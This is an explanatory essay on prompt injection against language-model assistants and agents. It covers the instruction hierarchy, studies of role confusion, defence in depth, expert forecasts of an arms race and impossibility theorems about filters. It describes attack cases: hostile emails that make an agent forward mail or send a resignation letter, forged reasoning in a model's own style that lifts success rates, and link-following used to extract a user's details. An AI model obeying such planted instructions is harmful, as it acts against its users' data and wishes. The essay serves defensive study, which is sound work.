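# Prompt injection: layered defence, arms races and the prospect of a stable equilibrium

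## How prompt injection works and what a stable defence would mean

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions its user or developer did not give. When these models only answered questions, a successful attack mostly produced an embarrassing reply. An attack can do more harm to users of agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, a browser or a code runner. Whoever hijacks an agent can send, delete or buy things in the user's name. Attackers keep getting round the defences that developers add. Whether the two sides can ever reach a stable equilibrium depends partly on how the attack works and partly on what counts as stable.

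### One stream of text

Suppose an email assistant has standing instructions from its developer to help the user with their mail, and tools for reading, sending and forwarding messages. The user asks for a summary of the latest message, which is from a stranger. Most of the message proposes a time for a meeting, but one sentence asks the assistant to forward the user's recent mail to an outside address. The assistant should only summarise the message. If it forwards the mail, the stranger has hijacked it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, opens with much the same case.

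A human secretary could easily tell the boss's request from a stranger's letter because the two arrive by different routes. The software around a language model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier output and the text of the incoming message into a single sequence, which it splits into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes to the model. The model predicts the next token, the software appends it, and the cycle repeats.

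The sequence does carry labels, because a fixed formatting rule, the chat template, gives each segment a role such as system, user or tool. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that special tokens mark where each segment begins and ends, and only the software can insert them. If a stranger types the same characters into an email, the model receives them as several ordinary tokens. So in principle a model can always recover the source of a passage by finding the last genuine marker before it and reading the role next to that marker, which is simple enough for a two-layer network. But the label is only part of the input, and whether the model acts on it depends on its training.

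Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. He traces it to a post by the Twitter user @himbodhisattva on 13 May that year (Willison, 2025). *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) reported examples in which Riley Goodside had diverted OpenAI's GPT-3 from a translation task with instructions in the text it was supposed to translate. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases, and Willison hoped for a similar cure, with separate slots for instructions and data. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

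Those early cases were direct injections, in which the user is the attacker, for example a customer who tries to persuade a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that the attacker need not be the user. They planted instructions in content that a model would later retrieve, showed that this worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems, and called it indirect prompt injection. The hostile email is an example in which the user is the victim.

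A jailbreak also comes from the user, but it targets the rules that a developer has trained into the model, such as a refusal to give dangerous advice. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing jailbreaking with prompt injection. By his test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text. The distinction is less clear in practice, since the same trick can often work for both.

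### Ranking the sources

The main attempt to make models respect the labels is the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources by authority that models are trained to follow. In OpenAI's current version, system messages from the model's provider rank first, followed by messages from the application's developer, messages from the user, and tool results. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) states the rule exactly. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top of the ranking. If some responses in Bᵢ₋₁ also lie in Cᵢ, the rule keeps only those, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If none do, it ignores that role's instructions, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

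Read literally, this rule would let the hostile email through. The assistant can both summarise a message and forward the mail, so the two requests do not conflict and the intersection is not empty. Wallace and colleagues had dealt with this by assuming that the assistant should ignore every instruction it finds during browsing or tool use. That is safe, but it means ignoring some legitimate instructions too. If a user says "do what Anna asks in her last email", a sentence inside a tool result does carry the user's authority. A ranking of roles alone cannot distinguish Anna's email from the stranger's, because both arrive as tool results.

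The training uses example attacks. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to teach one model to plant distracting instructions in search results, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as though the planted text were absent. The trained model also became more resistant to kinds of attack left out of its training, though it sometimes refused harmless requests. Guo and colleagues went further, training GPT-5-Mini against a model that revised each attack to suit the current version of the defender. When human red teamers adapted their attacks, GPT-5-Mini kept to the hierarchy on 88.2% of prompts, up from 63.8% before the training, which is a large gain but still leaves it failing on nearly 12%.

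It is also unclear how much a model's obedience depends on the role. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models harmless but incompatible instructions, such as five ways to capitalise a name, and varied only how each one arrived. For tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to write a file, they sent an operator's policy first, either in the system (or developer) message, near the top of the hierarchy, or as the same labelled text in a user message. In all 26 combinations of model and reasoning mode, the models followed the policy less often when it was in the more privileged position. The study included no attackers and did not test the strongest models available, but a role that confers authority should not produce that result.

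### Style against label

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for an explanation of prompt injection in models' internal activations. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in each of five role labels, then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to tell which label surrounded a given token. Because the words were the same in every copy, the probe could learn only how the label affected the activations.

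They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that writes out private reasoning before it answers. With correct labels, the probe gave tokens in the reasoning segments an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all the labels removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user labels. The style of the passage was enough to produce the internal state that the correct label should have produced, even when the passage had a conflicting label.

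Across 200 real conversations and four open models, text written in the style of a user still scored between 76% and 88% as user text when it was placed under a tool label. The stranger's sentence in the email assistant example is this kind of text, a request that sounds like the user but arrives as data.

To find out whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues planted fabricated reasoning, written in the target model's own style, in user messages and tool results. On a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time across six models that had resisted nearly everything else. Silly justifications did about as well as plausible ones. When the researchers reworded the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the style, success fell from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the attack worked because of the style. They also tested ordinary injections, making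 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a secret file while it summarised a web page. They kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. Attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the command as least user-like and 70% of the time when it scored the command as most user-like.

The probes covered only open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the findings about model internals may not apply to the largest systems. In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues report that closed frontier models now mostly resist the forged reasoning. They suspect that these models have learned to distrust any text that resembles reasoning, including their own, but still do not track who wrote what.

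Edelman and colleagues later qualified this account, finding that models differ in which false cues mislead them. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but text that imitated the formatting of a conversation did. GPT-5.4 tended to show the opposite pattern. Training helped only against the kind of cue it covered. A Qwen model they trained on imitated formatting became no better at resisting misleading content. Their explanation is that style, formatting and the true label all agree during normal training, so a model can rely on any of them, and only an attacker makes them disagree.

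*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial counterpoint. The researchers wrote user messages that either ordered a model to carry out a command or asked it to summarise a note containing the same command, and varied the punctuation so that it didn't reveal which was which. A probe of the model's internal state distinguished the two cases with a score of about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Altering the component the probe relied on never changed the model's choice of tool at the earlier layers tested, but changed it in 82–98% of cases at later ones. The models were small, and the experiment varied the user's request, not the role label. Still, the results suggest that a model can encode the difference between an order and text to be processed well before the layers where that difference affects what it does. Better training might connect the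 encoding to the behaviour.

### Layers, races and three meanings of "stable"

If the model cannot reliably tell the user from the stranger, it should not be the only safeguard. Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that the whole system does not fail when one of them does. Hierarchy training is a model-level defence because it relies on the model to resist injected instructions. A rule in the mail software that blocks forwarding to a new address until the user confirms is a system-level defence, and it can still work when the model follows the injected instructions.

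An arms race is a contest in which each side's improvement prompts the other's, with no foreseeable end. Ye and colleagues expect one, a "perpetual whack-a-mole game", unless models learn to track roles properly. Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) reprinted the warning. Layered defence is compatible with an arms race, since a second safeguard may slow the race or make it require more of the attacker's resources without ending it.

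People who argue about whether defence can become stable often mean different things by "stable". The most demanding meaning is that no successful attack remains. Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat several older exploits but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. Establishing stability in this sense takes an argument about how the system is built, for instance that the mail tool cannot send to strangers whatever the model outputs. Testing can never establish it, because the next attack may succeed even after a thousand have failed.

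A weaker standard is that attacks still work but are no longer profitable. If an attempt costs the attacker c and has probability p of yielding V, attacking is profitable as long as pV > c. Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile email costs a tenth of a cent and works once in a hundred times. Sending it is then profitable whenever a success is worth more than ten cents. Greshake and colleagues noted early on that prompt injection takes less skill and money than other attacks on machine learning, which makes this standard harder to meet. But the defender can lower p through training, raise c by screening senders, and lower V by limiting what the assistant can reach.

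This comes closest to a stable equilibrium, in which neither attacker nor defender would gain by changing strategy, though many attacks may still succeed. It also assumes that attackers weigh their costs, as spammers do, but a government that wants one dissident's mail may not.

Or the arms race might continue, with both sides improving while the success rate of attacks stays low. OpenAI is aiming for something like this in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trains an attacking model and a set of defending models against each other in the hope of keeping pace with more capable adversaries. A low success rate on one date is weak evidence of this kind of stability. Showing it requires a series of measurements, each using the attacks current at the time, and maintaining it requires continued spending on defence.

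### Why the number of tries matters

Any claim about a low success rate should state how many tries the attacker gets. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a success rate of 1% per try, an attacker has about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 69 tries, and about a 63% chance in 100. To keep the overall chance to 1% over 100 tries, the defender has to reduce the success rate per try to about one in ten thousand.

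Real attempts are not independent, and this can help either side. If one mailbox in fifty has a weak set-up that lets an attack through half the time, and the other forty-nine never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who sends 100 messages to one randomly chosen mailbox has only about a 2% chance of getting in, because success depends almost entirely on whether that mailbox is the weak one. An attacker who sends one message to each of 100 randomly chosen mailboxes has a 63% chance of getting into at least one, the same as with independent attempts. The same average can therefore mean a low risk for a single user and a high risk for the company that runs the service.

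Attackers who learn from earlier attempts, however, succeed more often. In one of the GPT-Red experiments, Wallace and colleagues compared separate attempts with a series in which the attacking model saw the result of each attempt and revised the next. For the same number of queries, the revising attacker broke the defender's instructions in a larger share of test cases, and the gap widened with more queries. An attacker can also reuse a working attack, at least until the developer notices, so after a success in one mailbox, the chance of success in the next is far higher than 1%.

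Defenders can learn from failed attempts too, for instance by blocking a sender after several suspicious messages, but only if they see the failures. An attacker with an account on the same assistant can practise there and send the victim only the version that works, so the victim's mail provider sees just that one message.

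## Why many analysts expect an arms race, and who disagrees

Most of those who have published a view on prompt injection doubt that anyone will ever stop it completely. They include a national security agency, two companies that sell agents, and some of the best-known independent experts. Their reasons vary in strength, and only some point to an arms race.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

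In 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) suggested that prompt injection might turn out to be the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes in *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). By December 2025 David C, one of the agency's technical directors, thought the comparison dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he warned that security professionals who know SQL injection often assume prompt injection works the same way.

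Programs query databases in a language called SQL. SQL injection works when a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a query and the database runs that text as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer sends the database a query with a placeholder, and the database works out what the query does before inserting the visitor's text, so the text cannot become a command, whatever it contains.

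A language model has no such stage, because it handles all its text as one stream. Developers can add hierarchy training or mark the untrusted passages, but David C regards these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He therefore thinks it "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

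*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument and describes the model's input as a "single, undifferentiated sequence of tokens". That is slightly too strong, since the chat template labels each segment with a role. But the argument still holds, because nothing forces the model to act on those labels, whereas the database can treat the visitor's text in only one way.

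David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a highly privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its access. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers should limit the harm a confused model can do. He suggests that if an application cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

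By David C's account, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, and became rare on websites only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. Parameterised queries provided a structural fix, but programmers still had to be persuaded to use them, and the attack still turns up where they paste text into queries instead. Parameterised queries also generally cover only values, so a programmer who lets visitors choose a column to sort by has to check that choice some other way. Prompt injection has no comparable fix yet, at least inside the model, and companies are already putting language models into most of their software. David C fears a similar wave of breaches.

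### Rewording, adaptation and new tools

A second reason for pessimism is that language offers endless ways to say the same thing. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan likewise describe an endless supply of undiscovered attacks in their January 2026 essay, *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*.

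This argument is persuasive mainly because of the first one. A visitor can type endlessly many things into a web form too, but a parameterised query handles all of them because it never has to recognise an attack. The variety of language is a problem for defences that do have to recognise attacks, such as filters and trained models.

A third reason is that attackers move last. A company has to release its defence before outsiders try to beat it, and researchers have been breaking published defences of machine-learning systems for more than a decade. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that it expects adversaries to keep adapting. It had just updated Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, after its own attacking model found a new class of attack. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but an email in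 the inbox misled the agent into sending the chief executive a resignation letter.

OpenAI also claims some advantages over outsiders. It can read the agent's hidden reasoning, it knows how its own defences work, and it has a great deal of computing power for the search. Its attacking model had found strategies that appeared neither in its human red teaming nor in outside reports. This only partly answers the point about moving last, because an outsider needs just one attack that OpenAI's search has missed.

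Fourth, the attack surface keeps growing. Writing about its browser extension in late 2025, Anthropic noted that every page, advertisement and script an agent loads may carry instructions, and that the agent can then click, fill in forms and download files. Newer products read images and audio, and many keep a memory between sessions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary on a widely used list of risks, notes that an injection written into an agent's memory can affect every later session that uses that memory.

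Unlike the other three reasons, this one comes from companies' choice to add tools, not from the nature of language models. Schneier and Raghavan think that agents can have any two of speed, intelligence and security, but not all three. For a drive-through restaurant, they would pick speed and security, with an agent trained narrowly on food orders that passes anything else to a manager. Such an agent would be much easier to defend, but it would lack the generality that people buy agents for.

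### Unsolved is not the same as endless

The claim that prompt injection will never be fully solved is different from the claim that it is an arms race. OpenAI accepts something close to both, since it thinks prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and plans for a continuing cycle of finding attacks, retraining the model and finding more attacks.

Schneier and colleagues do not think anyone can fix prompt injection in current language models, but they want defenders to stop reacting to one attack after another. They divide an attack into seven steps: the attacker injects a prompt, gets round the model's safety training, finds out what the agent can reach, plants instructions that persist, sends the agent new commands, spreads to other systems and does the damage. A defender who assumes that the first step will succeed can still block a later one. If the agent cannot write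 to its own memory or contact unfamiliar addresses, many injections will achieve little. Such a system could become stable even though some attacks on it still succeed.

One can also expect an arms race without thinking it must last for ever. Ye and colleagues allowed that better role tracking could end the one they described, and SQL injection came under control after years of breaches.

Even the firmest statements tend to be qualified. Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but in the same essay they limit the claim to today's models and say they do not know whether anyone could build an immune one. Their pessimism rests on experience with existing models, which cannot alone show that every possible model would be vulnerable.

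### Scams, spam and phishing

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and social engineering, in which attackers deceive people rather than break into machines. If the comparison is right, prompt injection will probably keep causing losses that nobody manages to eliminate.

Email spam has more or less reached that state. Providers filter out most of it, senders keep going because each message costs almost nothing, and users delete what gets through. Phishing, in which a message tricks someone into giving up a password or a payment, does more damage, and its losses can be "managed" without being small or falling. Banks and employers have contained them partly by training people, but also by adding a second step to logins and delaying unusual payments, which limits what people can lose when they are deceived.

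Phishing is a closer comparison for agents than spam. A junk message that slips past the filter wastes a few seconds of its reader's time, but an injection that slips past may cause an agent to send confidential files before anyone looks. Agents and people also fail differently, however. A trick that fools one employee may not fool the next, but thousands of customers may be using copies of the same model, so one working attack can spread quickly. Repairs spread quickly too, since OpenAI could send a retrained model to every Atlas user, whereas a bank cannot retrain all its customers overnight. The contest may therefore move faster than the one against phishing, but it isn't obvious which side gains.

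Schneier and Raghavan consider models far more gullible than people, who tend to stop and think when something feels wrong, though they concede that people fall for scams all the time. OpenAI says it wants users to eventually trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Even such a colleague occasionally clicks on a malicious link, so OpenAI could meet this goal without eliminating successful attacks.

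### The dissenters

The most optimistic recent statement comes from Anthropic's Cat Wu, about Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. In its "auto mode", a second model checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) quotes Wu as telling him on stage at a conference the month before that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". She said the main risks, including prompt injection and data theft, were far lower than when relying on the average human reviewer.

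Her colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that Anthropic should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison's term for an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way of sending data out. The company had commissioned an evaluation in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. It was also confident enough to make the mode standard on most of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps.

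Wu could be right even if Schneier and Raghavan are also right that models are more gullible than people. Schneier and Raghavan had in mind a restaurant worker who hears a strange request, while Wu was talking about a programmer who has to approve one command after another and soon stops reading them. Willison, one of the most persistent pessimists, agrees with Wu that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval.

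Wu's claim also covers only the main kinds of attack on one product, and "pretty much" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic is more cautious about browsers, where in 2025 it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and said that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk. Its help page for Claude in Chrome still ranks prompt injection as the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser. The difference may be because a coding agent spends much of its time on files the user has chosen, while a browser agent may meet any page on the web.

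Willison has moved somewhat towards the optimists. In June 2026 he described a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from one assistant, and he accepted that training had made injections much harder. But he still would not use an agent where a single successful injection could do irreversible damage. He asked for more independent testing of auto mode, and doubted that any version of it could catch a hostile software package that looked like a normal part of the task.

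Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked, by his count, 80% of the time. The agent ran hostile code from a download without detecting it. Willison later accepted a reader's objection that this was not really prompt injection, since the agent had not followed any planted instruction. The result therefore does not directly refute Anthropic's figures, but users could still lose files to such an attack.

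Other researchers disagree on different grounds. They accept that the model may always be open to deception, but argue that ordinary program code around it can guarantee that certain kinds of harm never follow. David C credits Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, with one of the first detailed designs of this kind, set out in 2025. He also borrows a simpler rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email could no longer forward the user's mail, because the stranger has no right to do so.

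Willison belongs in this camp as much as among the pessimists. He distrusts protections that rely on another model, but he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which uses fixed rules to restrict the data ChatGPT can send out. With the mode on, an injection can still distort the answer a user gets, but it has far fewer ways to steal the user's files.

A fixed rule blocks only the attacks its author thought of. Anthropic had restricted the addresses from which Claude's chat assistant could fetch pages, to prevent data leaks. Willison describes how Ayush Paul found that the assistant could also follow links inside pages it had already fetched, and used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the assistant's ability to follow such links. This was another round of patch and bypass, but the patch closed a whole route, so rewording the attack would not reopen it.

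### How far to trust the experts

In August 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project, a large community of security practitioners, published *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), which ranks the main risks to applications built on language models. Prompt injection came first for the third edition in a row. According to Invicti, a vote of practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data for the rest. This offers a rare chance to compare expert opinion with recorded events. The data came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

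Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the ranking's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean cases reach the databases. That may be true, but the count would look the same if practitioners were overrating the threat, if most criminals still had easier ways to make money, or if those who recorded the incidents had classified them by the damage rather than by how the attacker got in. The vote and the data agreed on "excessive agency", meaning agents with more power than they need, which rose from sixth place to third.

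The vote was also wrong in the other direction. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data. People who attack and defend these systems for a living are well placed to explain why a particular defence fails, but they seem less reliable on how often each kind of failure occurs. A forecast of an arms race depends partly on those frequencies.

Most of these analysts also have something to gain or lose. Security companies sponsor the OWASP project, and OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) lists the founder of the ranking, Steve Wilson, as an executive at Exabeam, which sells security software. Such firms do well when customers are worried. OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents, so their admissions that the problem remains open deserve more weight than their reassurances, although a warning can also shift some responsibility to the user. OpenAI ended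 its post by advising users to stay logged out of websites where possible and to check each confirmation request carefully. The NCSC has no product to sell, but a security agency is likely to get more blame for failing to foresee a breach than for discouraging a useful product.

Schneier is known for such warnings, and some of them soon become outdated. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), he complained that most developers were "just pretending" the problem did not exist, but four months later OpenAI publicly described prompt injection as unlikely ever to go away.

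These experts also did not reach their views separately. David C thanks Rehberger for discussions, quotes Willison and cites an earlier OWASP ranking. Schneier and Raghavan cite Willison too, and Willison draws heavily on Rehberger. They may well all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

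## What mathematics says about complete defence and equilibrium

Since 2025 several groups have published theorems about whether anyone can defend a language model completely. Their proofs can be checked directly, whereas experts can borrow their opinions from one another. The theorems are narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Each covers a particular kind of defence under particular assumptions, and engineers can often build something outside its scope.

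### Rewriting prompts

One common defence is a program that rewrites each prompt to make it safe before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such program can simultaneously give similar prompts similar rewrites (continuity), leave safe prompts unchanged (utility preservation) and make every prompt safe (completeness).

The proof assumes that every prompt x has a harm score f(x) that varies continuously with the prompt, and that x is safe if its score is below some threshold τ. It also assumes that some prompts are safe, that others score above τ, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning all in one piece. Then there must be a borderline prompt z that scores exactly τ and has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The rewriter D is continuous and leaves safe prompts unchanged, so it must leave z unchanged too. The model therefore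 receives a prompt that scores τ, which is not below the threshold, so the rewriter is not complete.

For example, let prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let each number be its own harm score, and set τ at 0.5. A rewriter that leaves 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and every other number below 0.5 unchanged cannot change 0.5 without a sudden jump. But the theorem fails if any one of its assumptions is dropped. A rewriter that can jump can change every number that is 0.5 or higher to 0. One that doesn't have to preserve safe prompts can replace every prompt with the same harmless sentence, which is secure but useless. If there are only two prompts, one safe and one harmful, with nothing in between, the rewriter can replace the harmful one with the safe one.

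Bhatt and colleagues point out that a borderline prompt may also do no damage, since the theorem holds even if the model answers the prompt with a polite refusal. Under their stronger theorem, clearly unsafe prompts also survive rewriting, but it applies only where the harm score rises faster than the rewriter can reduce it.

They tested this on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's harm scores, which covered 82 kinds of prompt, 66 of them unsafe. A smooth rewriter, designed to move prompts almost along lines of equal harm, left 68 unsafe, including all three identified using the theorem. A rewriter that could jump up to eight squares on the map left none unsafe. The jumping rewriter had the advantage of having every score in advance, but the result suggests that giving up continuity can be enough to make every prompt safe.

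Real text is not continuous, since adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. Bhatt and colleagues proved a milder result for a finite set of prompts. A rewriter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all the others safe must give at least two different prompts the same result. If it turns a hostile email into a clean one, it must also leave that clean email unchanged, so both end up identical. A filter that deletes a hostile sentence is supposed to do this, but a copy of the original is worth keeping for anyone who later investigates the attack.

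The trilemma does not cover safety training, human review, output checks, or filters that block a prompt instead of rewriting it. It also does not cover permission checks, because they act on what the agent tries to do rather than on what it reads.

### Filters weaker than the model

Companies usually want a filter that blocks hostile prompts to be much smaller and faster than the model it guards, since otherwise it would add a lot to the cost of every request. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, there are hostile prompts that no much faster filter can distinguish from innocent ones.

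The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve, however many computers are used. A hostile instruction hidden in such a puzzle can pass for ordinary text because the filter can't run long enough to solve the puzzle, though the model can.

This needs three assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. The filter must be significantly faster than the model. The model must also look for such puzzles and follow the instructions inside them, which Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They proved that such a model could exist but did not show that any product resembles it.

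They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography tend to become real. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole over $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain, by using a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a good reason not to treat a fast filter as a guarantee, but it is little evidence of how often real filters fail.

Separate theorems in the same paper cover filters that edit prompts and filters that check the model's output. An output filter can miss harmful answers even if it runs for longer than the model, provided that harm is extremely hard to compute. But Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Harm by agents is often easy to recognise. For example, a single look-up shows whether an assistant is about to write to an address its user has never used, however well the attacker hid the instruction.

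### Fixed rules and unprovable truths

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the broadest claim, that every fixed set of guardrails lets some hostile prompts through, whatever technology it uses. He argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

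His proof instead shows that a checker cannot prove certain true statements about the length of computer programs. It follows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. For a large number n, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts x, because there are infinitely many such prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or less. Suppose the checker could prove the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all possible proofs, stop at the first that works and output that prompt. Writing n into the program takes only about log₂ n bits, so when n is large the program is far shorter than n bits. It would output a prompt that no program so short can output, which is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove the statement for any forbidden prompt.

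This limit is real, but it concerns proofs about how complicated a prompt is, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about its complexity. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, though it would be useless. Vassilev also gives a version for prompts of limited length, which is even weaker. In one of its two cases, the statement that the checker cannot verify is false, so the checker has not missed anything.

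His practical observations are sounder. Modern models accept such long inputs that nobody could test every possible one, and he advises continuing to search for new hostile prompts and adding rules against them.

Pérez-Acle (2026) makes a sounder argument of a similar kind in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. He imagines a gatekeeper who must decide, from the code alone, whether to run programs that an AI assistant has written. One program checks even numbers in turn, from 4 upwards, and does something forbidden if it ever finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when he wrote. More generally, no set of mechanically checkable rules can approve every safe program and no unsafe one. Such rules would solve the halting problem, but Alan Turing showed that no program can determine in every case whether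 a given program will ever stop.

The gatekeeper still has options. Anyone watching a running program will notice if it breaks a prohibition, and a permission check can refuse a forbidden step when the program requests it, without predicting anything. Leaks are harder to confirm because that requires comparing what the program would publish given different secrets. Pérez-Acle also shows that a gatekeeper can use a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, while leaving doubtful cases undecided. In his simulations of 2.2 million random programs, undecidable cases were a problem mainly when someone had designed them, though attackers would design such cases.

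### When an attack looks just like a request

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give a short proof of a theorem that is much harder to get around. Suppose an email asks an agent to pay a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it, which the agent cannot check. The agent should pay if the approval is genuine and refuse if an attacker invented it. Because the agent sees the same thing in both cases, it pays with the same probability p. It therefore makes the wrong choice with probability p when the claim is false and 1 − p when it is true. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more.

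More training cannot change this because the agent lacks information, and a human clerk with the same information would do no better. Adding a filter or permission check helps only if it brings in new information.

Verification helps. If the agent can look up the approval in the finance department's records, it can tell the two cases apart and the theorem no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that such ambiguous cases exist in every deployment. They forecast, but do not prove, that these cases will become more common as agents work more independently.

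The theorem does not determine which error is preferable. Suppose 1% of such claims are false, paying a false one costs £500, and refusing a genuine one wastes £5 of staff time. Always paying then costs an average of £5 per claim, almost the same as the £4.95 for always refusing. But an agent that always pays will attract more false claims, so the best policy also depends on how attackers respond to it.

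### A guarantee from permissions

Some mathematical results favour the defender. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. It compares each with a reference agent that has the same plan and permissions but never obeys instructions in what it reads. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn no more from it than from the reference agent.

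Suppose a user wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who injects an order to send the calendar gains nothing, because a request for a meeting would have got the same reply. If the injection also gets the assistant to send a password reset code, that is a leak, because no request would have made the reference agent send one.

Dongol proved that an agent is secure in this sense if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, the system has permanently removed every tool that an injection could use. This holds no matter how easily injections can manipulate the model. The order matters because if the agent reads a stranger's email, then a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, an injection in the email can make it send out the secret before it loses that ability. He checked the theory with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies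 proofs, in about 31,600 lines.

This defence makes an assistant less useful. An assistant that can no longer send messages once it opens an email cannot reply to that email. The theorem doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the same ability, and an agent that can do nothing at all easily meets the guarantee. The guarantee covers only leaks, so an injection might still delete files or distort a summary. It also assumes that each injection triggers a single action, at a moment that does not depend on the user's secrets.

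Security also depends on what the attacker can observe. In one of Dongol's examples, the user must approve the exact wording of every message before it goes out. An injection asks the agent to send a private value. The system refuses unless the value matches the approved reply, in which case the message leaves one step early. An attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing, but one who can also time them can tell whether the two match.

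The theorem does not cover agents that choose each action as they go, as many coding and browser agents do, because they have no fixed plan to compare their actions with.

### Finding and repairing

Developers revise their defences over time. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, asked whether repeated testing and repair could eventually stop every attack. They see no conflict between that possibility and incompleteness results about fixed guardrails, since every version of a defence may miss some attacks even if later versions eventually stop each one.

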